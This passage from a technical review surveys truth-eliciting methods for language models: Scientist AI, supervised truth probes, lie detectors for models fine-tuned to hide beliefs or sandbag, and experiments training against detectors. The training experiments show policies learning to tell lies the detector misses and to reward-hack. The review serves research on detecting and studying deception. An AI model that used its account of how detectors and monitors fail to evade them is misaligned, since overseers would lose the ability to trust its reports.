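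Their own example shows how hard it is to apply the rule consistently. They list "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, though it is a conclusion drawn from many measurements, not a measurement, computation or proof. They also say that scientific theories should be entered as communication acts, so that the Predictor need not treat the current consensus as true. An astronomer in 1600 who made a similar exception might have entered "The Sun orbits the Earth" as a fact. Following the rule strictly would avoid this, but would leave even fewer facts from which to learn what the factual form means.

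### Whether the hidden variable means what the question means

Labelling a variable "the bridge closed" does not guarantee that the Predictor uses it to represent whether the bridge closed. The variable might instead represent whether a careful person would conclude that the bridge closed. The Predictor would then contain an evaluation simulator, even though no evaluator grades it.

Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn the intended meaning because it explains more of the data with a shorter description. One fact about a chemical compound can account for laboratory readings, papers in several languages and arguments between experts. A variable with a different meaning would fit some of these records but would need extra description to fit the rest. This argument has some force where measurements bear on the question. Geocentric answers can be as consistent with each other as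 Copernican ones, but a model that must also explain the planets' observed positions could favour the account with simpler laws.

The argument is weaker where people's beliefs differ from the facts without leaving a measurable trace. People write what they believe, so a variable for informed opinion may explain their texts at least as well as a variable for the truth. If "the claim is true" must be included as a possible explanation, the Predictor has to assign a probability to that phrase, but it gets no label showing what the phrase should mean.

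When an audience member asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named this drift in meaning, which he could not completely rule out. He suggested tests that compare the variables' meanings with those of a normal language model. These tests would catch gross errors, but a variable that tracks informed opinion instead of truth could pass them, since normal language models learn from the same human opinions.

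### Whether the impossibility theorems apply

Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. (Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers.) Their proofs do not depend on the system having its own goals, but the theorem about perfect feedback requires an honest system and an evaluation simulator to tie in training. If J met its requirement, they would not tie, because J covers queries about unobserved facts as well as observed ones, and any Predictor whose answers differ from the posterior would have a positive loss.

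The theorem is still relevant to whether developers can build J. They can calculate J only from the records and the prior, and people were able to check all the established facts in those records. If truth and informed opinion agree on all of these facts and explain the remaining texts equally well, the choice between the two depends on the prior. A prior that favours short descriptions helps only if truth is simpler to represent than human judgment, and Christiano and colleagues' complexity penalty has the same weakness.

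Bengio and colleagues say that their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because a network may contain information that it cannot express in statements. Their safety argument does not need a full solution, but it does need the posterior to reflect the relevant dangers, and none of their theorems proves that it will.

### Missing experiments

The case for Scientist AI is so far theoretical. Bengio and colleagues report no trained Predictor, no measured accuracy and no finished program for marking the data. Fornasiere and colleagues say that LawZero is testing each component at increasing scales, but give no results. LawZero's *Research* page describes an experiment on a different question, whether language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect disturbances to their own activations.

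Bengio and colleagues propose tests. Researchers could ask a model about the same claim in the factual form and the communication form, or check whether its answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation. They could also fine-tune an existing language model on marked data, although the full design starts from random weights to avoid inheriting habits from imitation. Most of these tests measure consistency, which an evaluation simulator can also achieve. A more demanding test would use questions that most written sources get wrong and for which the researchers have withheld a reliable answer. They could train one model on marked text and another on the same text without marks, then compare how often each repeats the popular error.

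Critics also worry that Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter, because leading AI systems are advancing so fast and cost so much to match. The podcast host Rob Wiblin reports this concern in his introduction to an interview with Bengio recorded in April 2026, along with doubts that the approach would be as technically solid in practice as in theory.

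## Truth probes trained on labelled statements

Scientist AI would represent truth as a separate variable from the start. A developer who already has a language model can instead train a probe on labelled statements to look for such a variable in the model's activations. Unlike CCS, which uses only consistency, this supervised method requires labels from someone who knows the answers.

### Building a probe

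Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt a probe designed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. They used several thousand short labelled statements, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" (false). They ran each statement through LLaMA 30B, a 60-layer model from Meta, and saved the activations for one token at one layer.

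The token has to come near the end of the statement because information in these models flows only forwards, so the activations for the first word cannot reflect the rest of the sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers (52, 56 and 60) because a model presumably has to process a sentence's meaning before it can represent whether the sentence is true.

The simplest probe adds a constant b to its weighted sum of activations and converts the total s into a number between 0 and 1:

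p = 1 / (1 + e^−s).

If the activations are 2 and −1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.3, and b = 0, the sum is 1.3 and p is about 0.79. Training pushes p towards 1 for statements labelled true and towards 0 for those labelled false. A real probe has thousands of weights, which together define a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers call it a truth direction if true statements lie further along it than false ones. Azaria and Mitchell used a small neural network, but later researchers mostly prefer the weighted sum.

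### Counting a probe's mistakes

To act on a probe's scores, a developer has to choose a threshold. Suppose she tests a lie detector on 100 lies and 100 honest answers.

| Detector's score | Lies | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 60 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 20 | 9 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 15 | 30 |
| Below 0.1 | 5 | 60 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the detector flags 60 lies and 1 honest answer. Its true positive rate (TPR), the share of lies it flags, is 60%, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of honest answers it flags, is 1%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises the TPR to 80% and the FPR to 10%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the share of honest answers the detector doesn't flag, rises from 0.80 to 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5.

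The AUROC here is the chance that a random lie scores above a random honest answer. It does not depend on a threshold, so a probe can have a high AUROC even if its threshold is badly placed. In this example, the AUROC is about 0.91 if ties within a row count as half. If all the scores halved on a new kind of text, the AUROC would not change, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag nothing.

Small choices in how the threshold is set can change a probe's main reported result. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) reported a true positive rate of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that the released code had set the threshold using scores for individual tokens, although the detector scores whole answers. Setting the threshold using whole answers lowered the true positive rate on a set of role-playing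 scenarios from 96% to 73.2%.

### New topics and negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann trained each probe on every topic but one and tested it on the topic left out. At layer 56, accuracy ranged from 73% for animals to 97% for capital cities, with 82% for scientific facts. The questions about capitals, however, overlapped with another set in the training data. These figures come from the best of ten probes, so they somewhat overstate how accurate a typical probe was.

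The researchers then added negations, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On negated scientific facts, accuracy at the same layer fell to 37%, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored negation would classify a statement and its negation the same way, so it would be right about the negation only when it was wrong about the original, which is roughly 18% of the time. The actual probe's accuracy was between that figure and chance. It seems to have responded largely to whether the words in a sentence belonged together.

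Levinstein and Herrmann also trained probes on all the original statements plus 550 negated statements about companies. The training data included the positive version of every scientific fact, but the probes still classified only 57% of the negated facts correctly. Training on many more kinds of sentence would probably help, but the labels would still limit what a probe can learn.

### The labelling trap

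Researchers can train a probe only on statements that people can label, but they want to use it on statements that people can't. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives examples of statements with no agreed label, such as "most people won't benefit from taking multi-vitamins" and predictions about the economic effects of climate change. Once researchers remove disputed statements, nearly all the remaining true ones are also widely believed, easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. A probe could detect any of these properties instead of truth and still score well on the test set.

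This is the same problem as with the reporter, where the direct translator and the human simulator fit the training data equally well. Mistakes in the labels can make a probe for common belief fit better than a probe for truth. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's data labels as true the statement that humans have five senses, which is a common belief but not clearly correct.

A linear probe can pick up the model's own representation of what people believe, even though it can't learn to simulate a person from scratch the way a more powerful reporter could.

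To separate these properties, researchers need statements on which the properties differ, not more labels of the same kind. Popular misconceptions that experts have corrected can distinguish truth from common belief, but not from expert belief. For that, researchers would need cases in which they know the experts are wrong, and such cases are rare almost by definition.

### From easy questions to hard ones

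The best evidence that probes can get past this limit comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*. The researchers fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve tasks, producing 96 quirky models. Each answers correctly for "Alice" and makes systematic mistakes for "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

A probe trained on Alice's contexts could learn to track either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, because the two are always the same there. In Bob's contexts, where they differ, probes at middle layers mostly still gave the correct answer, while those at later layers were less predictable. The researchers therefore recommend using the earliest layer that performs nearly as well as the best one on the training distribution.

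The most demanding test used only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions for training and the hardest quarter of Bob's for testing. To measure success, the researchers calculated

(AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling was the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts, which averaged 0.87. The floor was the AUROC of a probe trained to reproduce Bob's mistakes, which averaged 0.53. The best method, a supervised probe that read both possible answers to each question, closed 75% of the gap, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79. CCS closed 54% when trained on the same easy questions. The share closed by the best method ranged from 40% on science questions to 92% on judging the sentiment of a text, excluding two tasks on which the floor and ceiling were too close for a useful comparison.

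These results show that a probe can recover correct answers even when a model has learned to output wrong ones. However, the fine-tuning also taught each model to give correct answers in Alice's contexts, which may have made those answers unusually easy to read from the activations. The hard questions were also only modestly harder than the easy ones. In the addition task, they used larger numbers, but the researchers could still calculate the sums. The experiment doesn't test questions so hard that every available label reflects human judgment instead of the truth.

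The researchers argue that even an imperfect probe can be useful if its mistakes differ from those in the model's output and those of human annotators. If the probe disagreed with either, the answer would be worth checking. But a probe that learned human opinion from the labels would make the same mistakes as the annotators, and this is hard to rule out using questions that everyone can answer.

### Probes for hallucinations

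For ordinary factual errors, developers can get more labels by searching the web. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had language models write long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each item and marked those it could not support. The researchers trained probes on these labels to score each token as the model writes it.

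The error may be in only part of a marked phrase, such as the final digits of "born in 2002", so the training loss uses the highest score within each phrase as well as the scores of individual tokens. The researchers also tried LoRA probes, which add a small set of trainable weights to the language model to make its activations easier to classify. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B, with the TPR measured at an FPR of 10%.

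| Text | Linear probe, AUROC | Linear probe, TPR | LoRA probe, AUROC | LoRA probe, TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.87 | 65% | 0.90 | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.87 | 65% | 0.91 | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.95 | 86% | 0.98 | 95% |
| Mathematics solutions | 0.86 | 69% | 0.88 | 65% |

Alternatives to the probes that use only the model's uncertainty about its own words had an AUROC of at most 0.71 on the long factual answers. The probes did well on medicine and mathematics without training on those datasets, but they transferred less well from short answers to long ones. Probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, however many trivia questions the researchers added. This is inconvenient for developers because short answers are much cheaper to label.

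Errors in the labels limit both how well a probe can be trained and how accurately it can be tested. When the researchers planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. A probe that disagrees with the labels may therefore sometimes be right.

Obeso and colleagues also used probes trained on one model to check text written by another. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the probe's result on its own model's text. The probe in this test uses the activations of the model reading the text, so it can't detect anything private in the state of the model that wrote it. It probably detects whether the text fits the reading model's knowledge. Probes on larger models did better, and text from larger models was harder to check, as one would expect if that knowledge were the limit. Such a probe can catch careless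 falsehoods but would help little with claims that only the writing model could evaluate.

A developer can use such a probe to stop an answer as soon as one token's score crosses a threshold, and have the model say "I don't know" instead. On a set of difficult factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of its attempts right. Stopping answers with the probe made the remaining ones more accurate, but reducing errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues consider this too large a loss for practical use. Their method also targets invented items, so it can miss a false claim about how two real people or events are related.

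### Truth directions that move during a conversation

A probe trained on isolated questions may fail later in a conversation, even on the same questions. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on activations from Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They gave the model questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", each followed by "Yes" or "No", and recorded its activations at the answer. The probe separated true answers from false ones.

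They then added, before each question, a short exchange in which a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model gave two false answers. The probe now scored false answers above true ones. It had apparently learned to detect the appropriate answer for the model to give, which is normally the true one.

To fix this, Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe on data that included opposite-day examples. They tested it on longer conversations, including one in which the model's character talks about chakras and finally describes itself as a god. The probe's scores for basic science questions remained mostly correct, but its scores for questions about the topic of the conversation reversed. The model's own accuracy on questions about chakras also fell, from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts was still 95%. A developer checking the questions about chakras would therefore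 have found that the model's answers agreed with the probe's scores, even though both were wrong.

The reversal happened even when the researchers pasted in a conversation written by another model. In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the scores switched back and forth with the speaker. Lampinen and colleagues think this reflects role-play more than a change in the model's stored knowledge. A clearly fictional story about a civilisation inside the sun had little effect. The changes were somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and small in a 4-billion-parameter one, so the problem may grow with scale. But the researchers tested only a few conversations, several of them deliberately strange.

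Checking a probe only at the start of a conversation is therefore not enough. Rechecking it on general facts during the conversation is not enough either, because the probe may still classify those facts correctly after it has failed on the subject under discussion.

### Lies told for a purpose

Researchers need evidence that a model believes something else before they can label its false statement a lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses data from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from four open models. It counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right.

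That test works less well for models that were trained to give false answers. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes another part of Liars' Bench, in which models answer true-or-false questions wrongly only if the prompt begins with a certain type of phrase, such as a man's first name or a formal greeting. Such a model might represent its answer as false internally, or it might just have learned to link the phrase to the wrong answer. Existing detectors performed near chance on many parts of Liars' Bench, but if some of the "lies" were only learned links of this kind, even a perfect lie detector would have missed them.

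Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to build a fairer test. They fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to produce 13 models with hidden behaviours. One believes that its user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when the user asks for a translation into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Another deliberately does badly on mathematics questions in English. The researchers kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also checked that the belief affected behaviour in new situations. The gender models based on Qwen 3.6 acted on their belief in 78% of held-out cases, and the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions.

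They tested two kinds of probe. The first, based on the work of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, reads activations from the answer itself. The second reads activations at the model's "yes" or "no" reply to the question "did you lie?" They trained this second probe on models that confessed and on models that continued to lie. A third detector uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions instead of activations. The table gives median results for lies the model was prompted to tell and for lies that came from fine-tuning.

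| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe shows why the threshold matters. Its AUROC of 0.75 means that, given one lie and one honest answer, it ranked them correctly about 75% of the time. But the researchers set the threshold using ordinary answers, as a developer would have to, and at that threshold the probe did hardly better than guessing.

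Cooney and colleagues had already trained new probes for each fine-tuned model, so retraining would not help. To find the cause, they gave the original models prompts describing the same gender behaviour. The "did you lie?" probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on these, so fine-tuning probably made it fail. The probe on the answer did badly even on the prompted models, which suggests this type of lie was too different from its training data.

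A language model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours it, because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning. All such tests share this circularity. To prove that a model is lying, researchers must first detect the lie in some other way, so their tests leave out lies that no available method can detect.

Across 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. This may mean that capable models represent lying more clearly, but the trend covers only prompted lies. Even on these lies, the best single-layer detector that did not read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91 on GLM 5.1, one of the strongest models. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes,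 though they may still be useful alongside other auditing methods.

Asking a model whether its own statements are truthful is a strong alternative to using a probe. Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on several models, including on lies the models had learned through fine-tuning, and found an average AUROC of 0.82. Their best technique, which first fine-tuned the classifying model for honesty, reached 0.88. The two studies used different models and lies, so their figures are not directly comparable, but a probe needs to outperform asking the model to justify the extra work.

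Models trained with flawed rewards may be even harder for probes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that probes that had worked on a simple artificial model failed on one that Wen and colleagues had trained with an imperfect reward. Nobody had told that second model to lie, so it is closer to what developers might produce by accident.

A model can also deceive without saying anything false, so even a probe that detected every false statement would miss some deception. For example, if someone asks whether the diamond is safe, the model could answer "the camera shows it in its case", which may be true even when the camera is showing a fake picture. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive in this way.

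### Whether a probe reads beliefs

A probe may predict the truth without showing what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to a person who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not the uncle's beliefs. In their later paper, they propose four requirements that an internal representation should meet, at least to some degree, before researchers call it a belief.

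The first requirement is accuracy on questions where the model should know the answer. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model performs well, and a representation that was usually wrong about simple facts would explain little. Typical probes meet this requirement on familiar material.

The second is coherence. If the representation marks a statement as true, it should mark the statement's negation as false and its paraphrases as true. It should also be consistent on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". The probes that Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt clearly failed on negations. Better training data can improve coherence, but as with CCS, coherence alone can't show that a probe has found truth.

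Uniformity requires the same method of reading to work across subjects. It matters most for escaping the labelling trap, because it would justify using a probe trained on cities and animals to check a claim about an AI system's plans. Herrmann and Levinstein see weak evidence against uniformity in Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark's finding that the truth direction differed between positive and negated statements about cities. They would also count a direction that reverses for some subjects as a different method of reading. By that standard, the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues tested are stronger evidence against uniformity, because the direction reversed for one subject and held for others within the same conversation.

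The last requirement is use, which means the model must rely on the representation when it produces its output. Researchers can test this, as Marks and Tegmark did, by changing the activations along the truth direction while the model classifies statements. If its verdicts change from "true" to "false", the model was probably using that direction. But Lampinen and colleagues found that the same intervention could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. Use is also hard to test outside simple classification, because a model trying to deceive someone needs accurate beliefs as much as an honest one does, and would use them to produce the opposite answer.

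Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time, and whether language models have any representation that meets all four requirements. If a model has none, a probe might fail because the model has no single belief to read. Honesty would then be hard to define for that model, and a more accurate probe would not solve the problem.

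## What happens when a truth detector becomes a reward

A developer with a probe that catches most lies may want to make its score part of the reward, which should push the model away from lying. The risk is Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

### Selection for a detector's mistakes

Training can make a detector less accurate without changing the detector. If the highest rewards go to lies that the detector misses, those lies become more common, and the detector catches a smaller share of the lies the model tells.

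Suppose 90% of a model's answers are honest, 9% are lies that the detector catches, and 1% are lies that it misses. The detector's true positive rate (TPR), the share of lies it catches, is then 90%. The model gets 1 point for an honest answer, loses 1 for a caught lie, and gets 2 for a missed lie, because graders prefer lies they don't recognise to honest answers.

How far training moves the model depends on the KL penalty, which is

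β × average of ln(π / π₀).

Here π is the probability that the policy gives an answer, π₀ is the probability that the reference model gives it, and the average is over the policy's answers. A policy that told only missed lies, which make up 1% of the reference model's answers, would have a penalty of β × ln 100 ≈ 4.6β. The table shows the policy that maximises average reward minus the penalty.

| β | Honest answers | Lies | Share of lies the detector catches |
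|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 96% | 4% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 8% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 38% | 62% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 0% |

A heavy penalty gives the developer roughly what she wanted, since lies fall from 10% of answers to 4%, but the detector catches only 31% of the remaining lies. With a light penalty, almost every answer is a lie and the detector flags hardly any of them. Telling only lies that the detector misses gains 1 point per answer over complete honesty but adds β × ln 90 ≈ 4.5β to the penalty, so it scores higher overall when β is below about 0.22. If such lies had started out a hundred times rarer, it would score higher only when β was below about 0.11.

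The example assumes that missed lies have something in common that the policy can learn. If the detector instead missed one lie in ten at random, every lie would earn 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.7 points on average, and training would discourage all of them.

Wong, Engels and Nanda tested the effect of random errors in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a loophole that let it collect the reward without solving the problem. They built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels for cheating. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these monitors did at least as well as real probes and AI judges that were equally or more accurate before training.

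In this experiment, code earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and lost 3 if the monitor flagged it. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time and erred at random, cheating earned an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. An honest attempt, which succeeded about 35% of the time, earned more, at 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. A developer therefore needs to know whether a detector's mistakes follow a pattern, as well as how many it makes. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about learnable mistakes makes the same distinction for evaluators.

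### Training on labels from a lie detector

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies a developer who can hire two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers prefer a deceptive answer if they don't know it is deceptive, while expensive ones always recognise the deception. To save money, the developer trains a lie detector on a few expensive labels and sends only the answers it flags to the expensive labellers.

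Cundy and Gleave had language models write about 65,000 examples, each with a true and a deceptive answer to the same question. In one, the prompt tells an assistant for an entertainment app that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The true answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. The researchers counted an answer as deceptive only if the prompt directly contradicted it.

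They trained the detector, a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, on 5% of the examples. It had an AUROC of 0.993. They used 90% of the examples for training the policy and kept the last 5% for testing. A missed lie earned a reward of 2, a true answer 1 and a caught lie −1. They converted these rewards into simulated preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula, so a labeller would choose a missed lie over the truth 73% of the time and a caught lie 12% of the time. (Cundy and Gleave print 5% for the second figure, but their formula gives 12%.)

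If the detector catches a lie with probability d, the average reward for lying is

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d.

The expected reward for lying exceeds the reward of 1 for telling the truth only when the detection rate, d, is below one third. When d is 80%, it is −0.4.

The same formula explains why a developer might be tempted to use such a detector. Suppose one in ten of 120,000 answers is a lie. Cundy and Gleave calculate that a detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5% would require about 18,000 expensive labels, including those needed to train it. If the developer used the same number of labels for random checks, she could check only 15% of answers, and lying would earn 2 − 3 × 0.15 = 1.55. Random checks would therefore reward lying, while the detector would punish it, provided the policy didn't adapt.

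Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy writes eight answers to each question, and training reinforces those that a reward model scores above the group's average. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), training makes the preferred answer in each existing pair more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the policy writes no answers. Both methods used the same labels. The table compares three of the trained policies with the original model.

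| Training method | Detector's TPR | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 22% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the policy changed abruptly from mostly honest to mostly deceptive. Once the TPR fell below about 75%, it lied in more than 85% of its answers. (Elsewhere in the paper, Cundy and Gleave put the turning point at about 70% or 60%.) With DPO, deception rose gradually as the detector got worse, but stayed below 25% at realistic TPRs. This is only limited reassurance, because the original Llama model already lied in 22% of its answers.

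The 70% TPR measures how often the detector catches the lies in the dataset, but the policy's reward depends on how often the detector catches the lies that the policy tells. The GRPO result therefore only appears to contradict the formula, which gives lying a reward of 2 − 3 × 0.7 = −0.1 at that TPR, well below the reward for honesty.

Suppose the detector catches 95% of one kind of lie, which makes up 70% of the lies in the dataset, and only 10% of the rest. The overall TPR is then about 70%. Lies of the first kind get an average reward of −0.85, and lies of the second kind get 1.7, so the policy can earn a high reward by telling only the second kind. GRPO lets the policy find these lies because it samples several answers to each question and scores each one. DPO uses one fixed pair of answers per question, which makes it much harder for the policy to learn which lies are rewarded.

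This reasoning also raises a doubt about the good results at high TPRs. Even when the detector catches 95% of lies, a missed lie earns 2, so the policy with the highest possible reward would still lie. Cundy and Gleave explain the good results by saying that the training data contains too few missed lies for the reward model to learn to recognise them.

A further experiment supports this explanation. Cundy and Gleave trained a second reward model on the exact rewards instead of preferences, which made it easier for the model to learn which lies the detector missed. The policy then became honest only when the TPR was above about 75%, compared with about 60% with the ordinary reward model. As the TPR rose from 70% to 88%, the share of missed lies that the second reward model recognised fell from about 55% to 35%, and deception fell from about 90% to 25%. Honesty in these runs depended partly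 on the reward model failing to recognise the lies the detector missed, so a developer who improved the reward model could make the policy less honest.

The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. At a TPR of about 70%, a β below 0.05 led to lies that the detector missed in around 90% of answers, while raising β reduced deception towards zero. At a TPR of about 90%, β made much less difference, and with DPO it had no significant effect. The penalty reduced lying because the reference model seldom lied, and with a dishonest reference model it would have helped to preserve the lies. Cundy and Gleave doubt that leading developers could use a heavy penalty, since the training of reasoning models relies on ever smaller values of β.

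Raising the detector's TPR also produces more false alarms, each of which sends an honest answer for expensive review. The FPR rose from 0.1% to 1% when the TPR rose from about 68% to 91%, and a TPR above 99% required an FPR of more than 10%. Cundy and Gleave tried avoiding the reviews by treating each flagged answer as a lie, which in a typical case would save 48,600 expensive labels. The policies were still mostly honest at TPRs of 80–90%, but deception rose again above 90%, perhaps because the false alarms gave the reward model extra information about the detector. They describe these results as preliminary.

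The experiment simplified the developer's problem in several ways. It used one dataset, simulated labellers, and test questions of the same type as the training questions. It did not measure how useful the answers were, although judging usefulness is the main reason to employ cheap labellers. The starting models had already learned to be fairly honest as chat assistants.

Larger models could make the method work better or worse. The detector's AUROC rose from 0.981 on a model with one billion parameters to 0.995 on one with 70 billion. But a larger reward model would probably need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave trained policies with one, three and eight billion parameters and found no clear trend.

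### Rewards read from a model's features

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reward a model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, for dealing with its own factual errors. They call the method reinforcement learning from feature rewards, where a feature is a pattern in the activations that represents a concept. Gemma answered about 20,000 questions that called for long, detailed replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, checked nearly five million claims in those replies by searching the web and marked 23% of them as unsupported.

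The researchers trained four probes on Gemini's labels and used them as follows:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and a second estimates how likely each claim is to be false.
2. If the estimate is high enough, the policy receives the claim again in a separate prompt. It chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a short passage that does so.
3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. The reward is this score multiplied by ratings of whether the passage is legible and to the point.

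During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the policy's text. The policy could therefore raise its reward only by changing its text, not its own activations.

Reading the rewards from probes cost about $3,818 for the first 300 training steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that asking Gemini to search the web and grade each passage would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. When the researchers chose the best of 256 passages for each error, using probe scores also gave a success rate nearly 15 points higher than using Gemma's own written ratings.

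The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58% compared with the original model. It wrote 32 possible passages for each flagged claim and used the probes to select one. For every 100 hallucinations by the original model, the reduction breaks down like this:

| Source of the reduction | Hallucinations removed |
|---|---|
| The trained policy made fewer errors in its first attempt | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the answer led to fewer errors later in it | 35 |
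| The corrections and retractions resolved errors themselves | 13 |
| Total | 58 |

Only the first 10 points of the reduction come from the model hallucinating less when it answers without help. The largest part comes from visible corrections, which affect the rest of the answer. For example, after the model writes that an earlier date was wrong, it continues more cautiously. It also makes 59 claims per answer instead of 64, which may account for a small part of the reduction. Without corrections in the text, the trained model makes as many claims as before training.

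Much of this benefit did not require training on the reward. When Prasad and colleagues gave the original Gemma the same monitoring and placed the corrections in its answers, hallucinations fell by an amount comparable to the 31% that the trained system achieved without corrections in the text. A developer deciding whether to train on probe scores should use the original model's reduction as the baseline for the 58%.

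The direct effect of corrections was also limited because the monitor caught only 56% of the policy's hallucinations. The policy resolved 58% of those, fixing 22% and retracting 36%. At these rates, it would resolve about 18 of the 55 hallucinations that remain after the first two reductions in the table. The net figure is 13, presumably because some corrections introduced new errors or withdrew true claims.

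Gemini provided the labels for the probes and also graded the final answers. If it wrongly accepts a certain type of false claim, the probes learn to reward such claims and the evaluation counts them as correct. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand, but a different grader would have given a more independent measure. They found little change on standard tests of ability, and in a blind comparison Gemini preferred the trained policy's answers 50.9% of the time. The reduction therefore doesn't seem to have lowered the quality of the answers.

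### Why the two experiments ended differently

In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, a lie that the detector missed earned the highest reward. Prasad and colleagues gave no separate reward for false claims. Their policy could do well by admitting or correcting an error, and defending a false claim earned it nothing.

Honesty was fairly easy to learn in both cases. The prompts in Cundy and Gleave's dataset contained the relevant facts, so the model only had to repeat them. Gemma could retract an unsupported claim, which was much easier than correcting it. Before reinforcement learning, 69% of its retractions succeeded, compared with about 15% of its attempted corrections. The researchers steered it towards three corrections for every two retractions so that it wouldn't rely only on retractions.

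Both detectors were also frozen and applied to an unchanged model. The incentive to lie therefore most likely explains the different outcomes, though the models, tasks and amounts of training also differed. Freezing a detector does not remove its mistakes, so it cannot protect a developer whose reward encourages the model to exploit them.

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write short biographies of famous people, with a reward for the number of facts, the share that were true, and overall quality. The model learned to add invented facts because the extra detail raised the reward more than the errors lowered it. A small model presumably runs out of true details quickly, which would also have made honesty harder to learn. Penalising the answers that a probe flagged did not reduce hallucination. The probe had found 68% of hallucinations in its own training data but only about 30% of those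 that emerged during the model's training.

| Experiment | What earned the most | Was honesty easy? | What the detector read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cundy and Gleave | A missed lie | Yes | An unchanged model | 8% to 93% lies with GRPO, depending on TPR |
| Prasad and colleagues | A good correction or retraction | Partly | An unchanged model | 58% fewer hallucinations |
| Wong and colleagues, biographies with a probe | Many facts, some of them false | Probably not | The model in training | No reduction at first |

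Changes to the training data, the threshold and the use of the probe cut hallucination by 9 points, while a more capable AI judge with a lower threshold cut it by 86 points. Training can therefore produce an honest model even when the reward favours false claims, if the detector is strong enough, as it was in Cundy and Gleave's experiments at high true positive rates.

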